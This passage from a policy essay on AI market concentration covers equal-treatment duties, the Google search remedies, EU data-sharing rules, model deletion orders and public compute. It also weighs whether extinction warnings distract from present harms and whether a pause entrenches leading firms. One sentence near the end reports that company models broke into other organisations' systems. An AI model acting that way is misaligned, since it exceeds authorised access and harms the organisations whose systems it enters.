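A duty of equal treatment limits how a company can use its market position without breaking the company up. Governments have long imposed such duties on railways and telephone networks. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), recommends similar rules for AI, alongside structural separation and public provision. It argues that rules set in advance will work better than antitrust suits, which come after the damage is done.

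They also argue that the AI industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate. This has proved truer of chips and cloud services than of models, where the leading supplier to businesses changed within two years.

Ramzanali and Rajan apply the idea to developers that sell access to their models. A developer couldn't unreasonably give one customer a worse price, speed or quality of service than another in a similar position. The rule would also cover the developer's own products. If Anthropic's coding tool got fast answers from Claude, Anthropic would have to provide them to a competitor that pays to use Claude in its own coding tool.

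Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a company that relied on Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic's executives openly said they didn't want to help their chief competitor, but Anthropic was also selling a coding tool that competed with Windsurf's. Ramzanali and Rajan worry even more about a developer that quietly slows a rival down, because the customer may never notice.

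The developer could still refuse criminals and spammers. But it has to ration access when computing capacity runs short, and a regulator would need to judge whether a slow response was a technical problem or an attempt to hurt a competitor. Equal treatment also does little to reduce concentration, since customers who can rely on the dominant supplier have less reason to look for another.

### The Google search order

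The Google search case has produced the most detailed order to share data. The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports that Google was paying more than $20 billion a year for these deals.

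In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop the payments. He thought banning the payments could hurt small browser makers that depend on the money and raise phone prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

Mehta wrote that AI "changed the course of this case", according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. He considered chatbots the first serious threat to traditional search engines in years, which weakened the argument for drastic measures. But he explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he also wanted to stop Google from using its search monopoly to dominate AI.

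The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years. Google may not make access to its app store conditional on phone companies taking its search engine or Gemini. It may still pay to be the default, but each deal must end within a year. It must also supply approved rivals with data and search results.

Some of the data describes Google's index, its catalogue of the web. For each page, a rival gets the address, the dates when Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and a note of any duplicates. This can help the rival decide which pages are worth visiting, but it doesn't include the pages themselves.

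The more valuable data comes from users. Google must share the records behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, which show what people searched for, which results they saw and how they responded. Google handles 90% of queries, so a search engine with 5% of the market needs 18 days to receive as many as Google receives in one. Rivals will get this data at least twice, and Google can charge them no more than the extra cost of providing it, but it doesn't have to reveal its algorithms.

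The order also lets rivals buy finished search results from Google, an arrangement called syndication. In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries, so it could send Google the hardest ones and handle the rest itself. The limit will fall over five years, at a pace the court has yet to set, so that rivals have to build search systems of their own. They can't use Google's results to train large language models, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

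To qualify, a company has to meet security standards, accept audits, show a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to American national security. It must prove this again every year. The national security test lets the government keep Google's data from Chinese companies, which addresses part of the objection about China.

Chatbot makers can qualify too, and Mehta said OpenAI should have no trouble passing the yearly check. Google objects that AI companies are already succeeding "as wildly as any technology in human history" and don't need its data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

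### What Google's rivals have gained

Rivals have gained little from the American order so far. The limits on Google's contracts are in force, but in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) doubts that they will help much. Even the court accepted that nobody could outbid Google for the default position. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to build Gemini into Siri in a deal worth billions of dollars. Sharma expects the data and the search results to help more, provided the terms are good and the data is recent.

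Data sharing has been slow to start. A committee of five experts has to advise on privacy safeguards and help decide who qualifies for the data, but in May 2026 it still had only three members. They had spent the first three months of the year negotiating the terms of their work, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). At that point, the department expected rivals to start receiving data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Once officials settle the privacy safeguards, Google has up to six months to implement them.

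In late October, Google accused the government of demanding more than the court had ordered (Dreid, 2026, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). A few days later, Mehta said he was worried that the preparations were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The government must give the court 45 days' notice before any sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a delay.

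AI companies may get less than search engines do. Chatbots often use "grounding", looking up current information on the web and basing an answer on it. Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the expert committee told Mehta in November that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking them from using the results for grounding. A chatbot could then show Google's results to a user but couldn't use them to write its answer, which is probably the use its maker wants most.

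The appeal could change all of this. Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least keep AI companies from getting the data. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

### Data sharing under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act works the way Narechania and Sitaraman recommend. It sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and the European Commission doesn't have to prove a monopoly before enforcing them. Google has had to obey the Act since March 2024.

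In July 2026, the Commission decided that Google's way of sharing search data had failed and specified what Google must do. AI chatbots with search functions can receive the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass security checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*.

| | American order | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
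| User data | Records behind two of Google's ranking systems | Queries, clicks, views and positions of results |
| How often | At least twice | Daily records |
| Price | Extra cost of providing the data | Based on cost |
| Use by AI companies | To serve users of a search engine or chatbot | To build search and grounding systems, but not to train general models |
| Duration | Six years for the whole order | Five years of access |
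| Start | Late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest | January 2027 |

The Act is slow, though faster than an American lawsuit. If Google meets the January date, rivals will get useful data nearly three years after the duty began. In the United States, more than six years have passed since the government sued.

A second decision concerns interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android, Google's operating system, which gives Google's assistant better access to the phone than rival assistants. From July 2027, users will be able to call up a different assistant by voice and have it book a taxi or suggest replies to messages, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). This helps AI companies reach customers without giving the companies past search data, but an assistant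 that can read someone's messages brings its own privacy risk.

Privacy is the strongest objection to data sharing. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Rare searches are the most likely to identify someone, but they are also the most useful to a small search engine, which already sees plenty of common ones.

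Regulators therefore have to make the shared data less useful to protect people, and Google has an interest in how far they go. It tells courts and the public that sharing endangers users' privacy, but strict anonymisation would also leave its rivals with less data. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission refused a method Google wanted, which would have removed more than 90% of unique queries. The final version still leaves out account details, exact times and some rare or long searches. Nobody will know whether the Commission struck the right balance between privacy and usefulness until rivals have used the data.

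### Collecting less and deleting models

The Digital Markets Act also bars a gatekeeper from combining a person's data from different services without that person's consent. Meta offered its European users a choice between consenting and paying for a subscription. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros because users had no free option that used less of their data.

Stricter laws would limit what a company may collect, for example to what it needs to provide the service a customer asked for. A map app could use someone's location to give directions but couldn't keep it for years to train a model. The dominant company would lose part of its advantage over newcomers, though no rival would gain any data.

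AI companies argue that such limits would put them behind China. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones couldn't use copyrighted work. Limits on personal data would probably hurt American developers less than losing copyrighted work, since much of a frontier model's training text doesn't come from private records.

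A model trained on data that a company had no right to use keeps much of what it learned even after the company deletes the data. The FTC has therefore made some companies delete the models too. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete the photos and the software it had built with them.

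A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. It too had to destroy any algorithms it had developed from the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order and a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

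Deletion removes the profit from breaking the law, which a small fine may not. But all three companies agreed to these terms in settlements, and none of them made frontier models. An order to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and serves millions of people would meet far more resistance. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but not to delete any models.

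Deletion orders also do little to reduce concentration. A large company can afford to train a replacement model on licensed data, while the same order might put a start-up out of business.

### Publicly owned compute

Governments can also weaken the cloud companies by offering an alternative, which Narechania and Sitaraman call a public option. A public body buys or rents chips and gives researchers and small companies time on them, free or at cost. It doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law or handle anyone's private records.

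California's SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A narrower law that he signed in 2025 set up a group to design the cluster. The EU has announced a 20 billion euro fund for several large AI computing centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

The American government's pilot, which began in 2024, is much smaller and relies partly on donations from the companies it might compete with. Microsoft contributed 20 million dollars in credits for its own cloud. OpenAI planned to spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, and at that rate it would use up 20 million dollars in about three and a half hours. A programme of this size can help university researchers, but it won't let anyone build a frontier model without the big cloud companies.

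## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Many people who want laws to break up companies or public computing programmes believe that warnings about extinction use up the money and legislative time these measures need. Gebru and her co-authors made an early version of this complaint in their reply to the 2023 pause letter. It returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

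The distraction argument is really four claims about cause and effect. They need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

### Four versions of the argument

One version of the argument is that members of the public who hear a lot about killer machines may worry less about biased software. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told El País in 2024 that the focus on existential threats takes attention away from what matters now. After Coxon's resignation, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) made the same argument about job losses and environmental damage from data centres.

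Other critics worry about money and staff. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cites the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a similar complaint, that groups worried about existential risk have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. Some people in those groups deny that they have more resources.

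Some also claim that talk of extinction sets the agenda for governments. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts legislative attention as well as money. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Meta was building frontier models and had little to gain from rules aimed at them, so the argument can serve large technology companies as well as their critics.

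The last version of this argument is that warnings of extinction make AI look more powerful than it is. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), exaggerating AI's abilities has also encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees that the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse. All of this could be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere.

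### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turned the argument into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise lists four effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who want to regulate themselves, a public debate that companies steer towards the future, and laws aimed at future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows logically, so whether the argument succeeds depends on whether the premises are true.

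For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Has it happened? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could help with both kinds of risk |
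| Executives dominate policy discussions | Partly. Academics and campaigners take part too | Probably not. The executives already had money and influence | It could, if they fight regulation |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | It could, if they played down current harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | It could in principle |

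Swoboda and colleagues note that Google withdrew its Gemini image generator in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and that Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable. A company trying to keep the public focused on the distant future would hardly have drawn attention to these errors. Swoboda and colleagues also note that Governor Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and fake content in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk.

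They also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to another. But they acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data may reduce discrimination without making a future system easier to control.

They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". This is a fair description of the evidence critics had offered, but the claims could still be true. Their version of the argument also requires all four effects, while a critic could rely on just one. They don't directly test whether grants and researchers have moved from one field to the other, which may be the easiest version of the claim to check.

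### What the headline experiments found

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

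The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers based the headlines on real ones but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

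Everyone then rated what AI might do. In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, the main question was whether AI would cause or be capable of causing various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this combined two questions, so in the second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, used all three measures.

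The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of people who read nothing.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
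| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

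The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every outcome instead of one of each kind.

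The published figures for the third experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on the rated impact of immediate harms. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a drop of half a point on the ten-point scale is very unlikely.

Hoes and Gilardi found that participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They conclude that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated.

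The experiments give some support to the claim that warnings inflate belief in AI's power, because the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for harm. But someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity won't necessarily buy shares in AI companies or trust AI with a medical diagnosis.

Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than months of news coverage, and the results don't show whether any effect lasts. The participants were survey-takers on the website Prolific, and they answered two years before the hacking incidents of 2026. The rating scales also let people express more concern about everything at once, without having to choose between concerns.

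### Why the results may not apply to institutions

Attention to one danger can displace attention to another when money, time, or space is limited, even if everyone involved remains just as worried about both. A foundation can't spend the same dollar on two grants, a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings, and a newspaper has one front page.

Policy can also change without a change in public opinion. A minister may appoint advisers who care mostly about extinction, or a donor may pay for staff in a senator's office. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had no such power. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treat the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

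### Newsrooms and research conferences

Extinction takes up a small share of news coverage of AI's negative effects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied 16,312 articles on these effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights problems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, and 1.9% covered environmental damage.

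These numbers have limits. The researchers used only English-language articles, and paywalls and dead links kept them from retrieving most of the ones they found. GPT-4o sorted the harms into categories and put about 15% of a hand-checked sample in a clearly wrong one. It did so badly on power and social structure that the researchers dropped that category, so the study doesn't measure how much coverage concentrated power received. The study also pools almost three years of articles, which hides any change after the extinction statement of May 2023.

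A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), did look at change over time. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones. Most articles weren't mainly about risk.

Extinction seems to get more attention when people debate AI's risks at length. *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds 209 conclusions about existential risk in a collection of speakers' arguments, compared with 120 about employment and 98 about human relationships. Counting articles also wouldn't show how broadcasters treat different sources. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, interviewers in September 2026 accepted the estimates of AI company insiders with little questioning, while critics were ignored or treated as token sceptics.

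The trend in academic research fits the distraction argument better. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it was larger than the share about AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

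But safety's larger share doesn't show that it took anything from ethics. The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so a field could publish more papers even as its share fell. The gap between 11% and 78% is also partly due to how Silva's classification defined the fields. It counted a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harm to people and groups, and as safety if it was mainly about making highly capable systems behave or protecting them from misuse.

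Few researchers work across both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field. Safety is therefore less likely to have grown by recruiting established ethics researchers, though the fields may still compete for students and grants.

Silva's review of companies' own safety rules is more worrying for people who care about present harms. Many frontier developers publish frameworks that specify which test results would make them add safeguards or stop. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but have no trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. A model that treated Black job applicants worse than others could therefore trigger no response under most of these frameworks, although laws and other company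 policies might still apply.

### Governments' agendas

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that there is a "visibility gap" between AI's actual consequences and the speculative dangers that governments discuss. Their main examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7 countries' Hiroshima process, a series of talks on AI rules. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms described into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented many harms, but it didn't measure how much time either set of talks spent on them, or whether that time would have been different without the warnings about extinction.

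The summit's programme partly supports their complaint. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international talks and national laws were better suited to dealing with the other harms. Without the fear of catastrophe, Britain might have held no summit at all, rather than one that spent longer on discrimination.

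By contrast, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

These examples come from an informal analysis that an AI governance researcher posted on an online forum in late 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it heavily. The researcher also looked at Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The researcher adjusted for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else affects both kinds of search,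 while admitting that this isn't true.

Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of extinction coverage. Narayanan, Bender and Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, all saw sudden jumps. Perhaps journalists who had reported the warnings wanted someone to answer them, in which case talk of extinction gave its opponents a larger audience.

Much of this evidence is now out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed protections against both present and catastrophic harms. A month later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images, so concern about national security and crime seems to have displaced work on bias more than fear of extinction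 did.

The best recent data on legislatures covers only AI and work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The share on this subject rose, but was still below 1% in 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, and only 2.3% to compensate workers. The paper didn't count speeches about extinction, but politicians who want to protect workers may be losing more attention to colleagues who want faster adoption than to people worried about extinction.

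### Where the money goes

Open Philanthropy's $336 million is a lot of money for a small research field. Work on present harms lost funding only if it would otherwise have received some of that money. The foundation grew out of a charity evaluator and has long funded global health, so without AI safety it might well have spent more on global health.

Work on present harms also continued to attract donors after the extinction warnings. DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, among others, received large grants from major foundations in 2023. On 1 November that year, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on rights, democracy and workers. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings. A slower shift in donors' priorities also wouldn't have been visible yet.

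Loi and colleagues give a more specific example of influence. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums in 2023. This shows that the foundation had access to an important office, but not that it changed the agenda. One of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

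The warnings of 2026 may have discouraged private investment, the opposite of what Nature feared. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they prompted calls for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning can still make a technology look valuable, but investors also have to consider whether a government will stop it.

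### The complaint in reverse

Some people who fear extinction think present harms get too much attention. In their view, fixing biased software while ignoring uncontrollable AI is futile. Tegmark said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Hinton told Rolling Stone that he considered machines overtaking humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

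Both men were ranking the dangers, and a ranking isn't evidence that work on one harms work on the other. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a better example, because he used other risks as a reason to reject a law against catastrophe. He objected that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked risks from smaller, specialised ones. But he also worried about burdening California's AI companies, so he might have vetoed the bill anyway.

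### How small a risk can society ignore?

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, replied to Nature's editorial on different grounds. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them.

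Price thinks anyone who says the risk of extinction can be set aside needs very strong evidence, more than those who take it seriously. Taking the risk seriously would waste some of society's effort if it turned out to be unfounded, but wrongly dismissing it could lead to everyone's death. He doubts that Nature's editors had evidence that strong, since leading AI researchers disagree with them.

A simple calculation shows how low the bar can be. Suppose a precaution costs as much as society would normally spend to save 1,000 lives. If it would entirely remove a risk to all eight billion people alive, it is worth the cost when the risk is greater than:

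$$\frac{1{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{8{,}000{,}000}$$

Loi and colleagues' main objection is that people who worry about extinction multiply a small probability by an almost infinite number of future lives, so that no present harm can ever compete. The calculation above doesn't do this, because it counts only people who are already alive. But it assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If the precaution removed only a thousandth of the risk, the risk would have to exceed one in 8,000.

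Price's rule could also justify too much. Anyone can invent a terrible disaster and demand action because its probability isn't zero. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger threatens an unimaginably large harm unless someone hands over their wallet. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Critics don't trust those probabilities. The Los Angeles Times reports that Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. Price answers that officials often have to act on rough expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He has a good case for studying the danger and watching for signs of it, since this requires giving up little. A long pause requires giving up far more, so it needs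 stronger evidence.

Price wants governments to deal with immediate and long-term risks together. He explains why extinction deserves some attention but doesn't show that this takes no attention away from present harms. Even if it does, that doesn't prove anyone has made a mistake. A government should probably move some staff from other problems to extinction risk if AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, but moving even one person is a waste if the chance is effectively zero. Much of the dispute over distraction is therefore a disagreement about how large the danger is.

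### What would settle the institutional question?

Researchers would need to know how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Checking whether that attention rose isn't enough, because interest in every aspect of AI has grown since 2022.

One way round this is to compare similar institutions that heard more and less about extinction. Suppose that committees in one group heard many such warnings, and their hearings on present harms rose from 40 hours a year to 50. In a second group that heard few warnings, hearings rose from 40 hours to 60. The estimated effect of the warnings is:

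$$(50-40)-(60-40)=-10 \text{ hours}$$

Time spent on present harms rose in both groups, but the warnings made the increase 10 hours smaller. The forum analysis couldn't have detected this effect because it mostly tested whether attention had fallen.

The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Coxon's resignation would be a poor test because it came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A lottery would be better. If more legislators asked for a foundation-funded AI adviser than the programme could supply, it could choose among them at random. Researchers could compare the bills, questions and hearings of offices that got an adviser with those of offices that didn't. Chueri and Törnberg's collection of speeches could supply some of the data if someone sorted it again to count both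 extinction and present harms.

To test whether AI safety takes money from AI ethics, researchers could follow each foundation's whole budget over several years. If a foundation's spending on ethics fell whenever its spending on safety rose, and stayed steady at similar foundations that didn't fund safety, the critics would have strong evidence that safety was displacing ethics. If the new money came out of global health instead, talk of extinction would still do harm, but to people with diseases such as malaria.

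## Would a pause concentrate power further?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all said they supported a slowdown. Smaller AI companies suspected that it would mainly protect the companies proposing it. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, as saying that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most compute, money and customers. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said people were right to be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its own position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to a dominant company or close.

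All three made the entrenchment argument, that a pause protects the firms already in the lead. Cohere and Perplexity compete with those firms, so they have a reason to oppose a slowdown even if the argument is wrong. Whether the argument is right depends largely on what the pause stops.

### A leader and a follower six months behind

David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model at the start would dominate the market. His institute develops open-source AI with support from the United Arab Emirates, and he said its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

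Suppose that developers normally improve their models by one point a month. The leader has 60 points and the follower has 54, so the follower is six months behind. A government then imposes one of three rules for a year:

- Under a freeze on all training, both developers stay where they are.
- Under a ceiling at the leader's level, nobody may train a model above 60 points. The leader has to stop, but the follower can continue until it reaches 60.
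- Under a delay on releases only, nobody may publish or sell a new model, but both developers keep training in private.

The effect of each rule depends on how the race would have gone without it. The follower might improve faster than the leader, at 1.5 points a month, by learning from the leader's released models. Or the leader might improve at 1.5 points a month by using its own better models for research. The table shows the gap between the leader and the follower after a year.

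| Rule | Both improve equally fast | Follower was catching up | Leader was pulling away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 points | 0 | 12 |
| Freeze on all training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ceiling at the leader's level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay on releases only | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The 4 in the bottom row arises because the follower runs out of models to copy. It reaches 60 points after four months, matching the leader's last release, and then improves by only one point a month. By the end of the year it has 68 points and the leader has 72.

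A freeze therefore hurts a follower that was catching up, but it helps one that was falling behind. A ceiling lets the follower catch up in every case. A delay on releases does not stop a leader that is pulling away. During the year's delay, customers would compare a 60-point model with a 54-point one, and then the leader would release a model 12 points ahead of its rival's.

The evidence is mixed on whether followers are catching up with the leading AI developers or falling further behind. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, says that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and that this gap will close by itself unless the government intervenes. But Meta could stay four months behind for years, so the size of the gap doesn't show that it is closing. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, which should help them gain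 ground. But METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the use of AI in research. A company with weaker models would probably get less help from them, so the leaders may start to pull away.

Even when a freeze keeps the gap between models the same, the leader can gain by continuing to sign up customers and earn money, while the follower loses its chance to win those customers with a better model. Bellamy pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give them more money to spend once the freeze ended.

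The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month ceiling at the level of GPT-4, so OpenAI's rivals could have used that time to catch up. The proposed ban on superintelligence would also set a ceiling, but above every current model. Amodei's waiting period would mostly slow the leader, because a company would have to wait only after training a significantly more capable model. Susan Rice's freeze on training and releasing new models comes closest to what the smaller companies fear, at least if it covers companies behind the frontier.

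A ceiling could still favour some large companies. If regulators capped the compute used in a training run, a developer with better methods would get a better model from the same amount of compute. And if every developer had an equally good model, more customers might use whichever one came with their phone or office software. Cohere could catch up with Anthropic, for example, and both could still lose customers to Google.

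### The cost of following the rules

Small companies also worry about paperwork and inspections. Townhall argues that an audit costs much the same whatever the size of the company, so a large developer can easily afford one and a start-up can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which is $200 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on the same service. Evaluating a smaller company should cost less, but probably not 75 times less, which is roughly what it would take for the start-up to spend the same share of its revenue as Anthropic.

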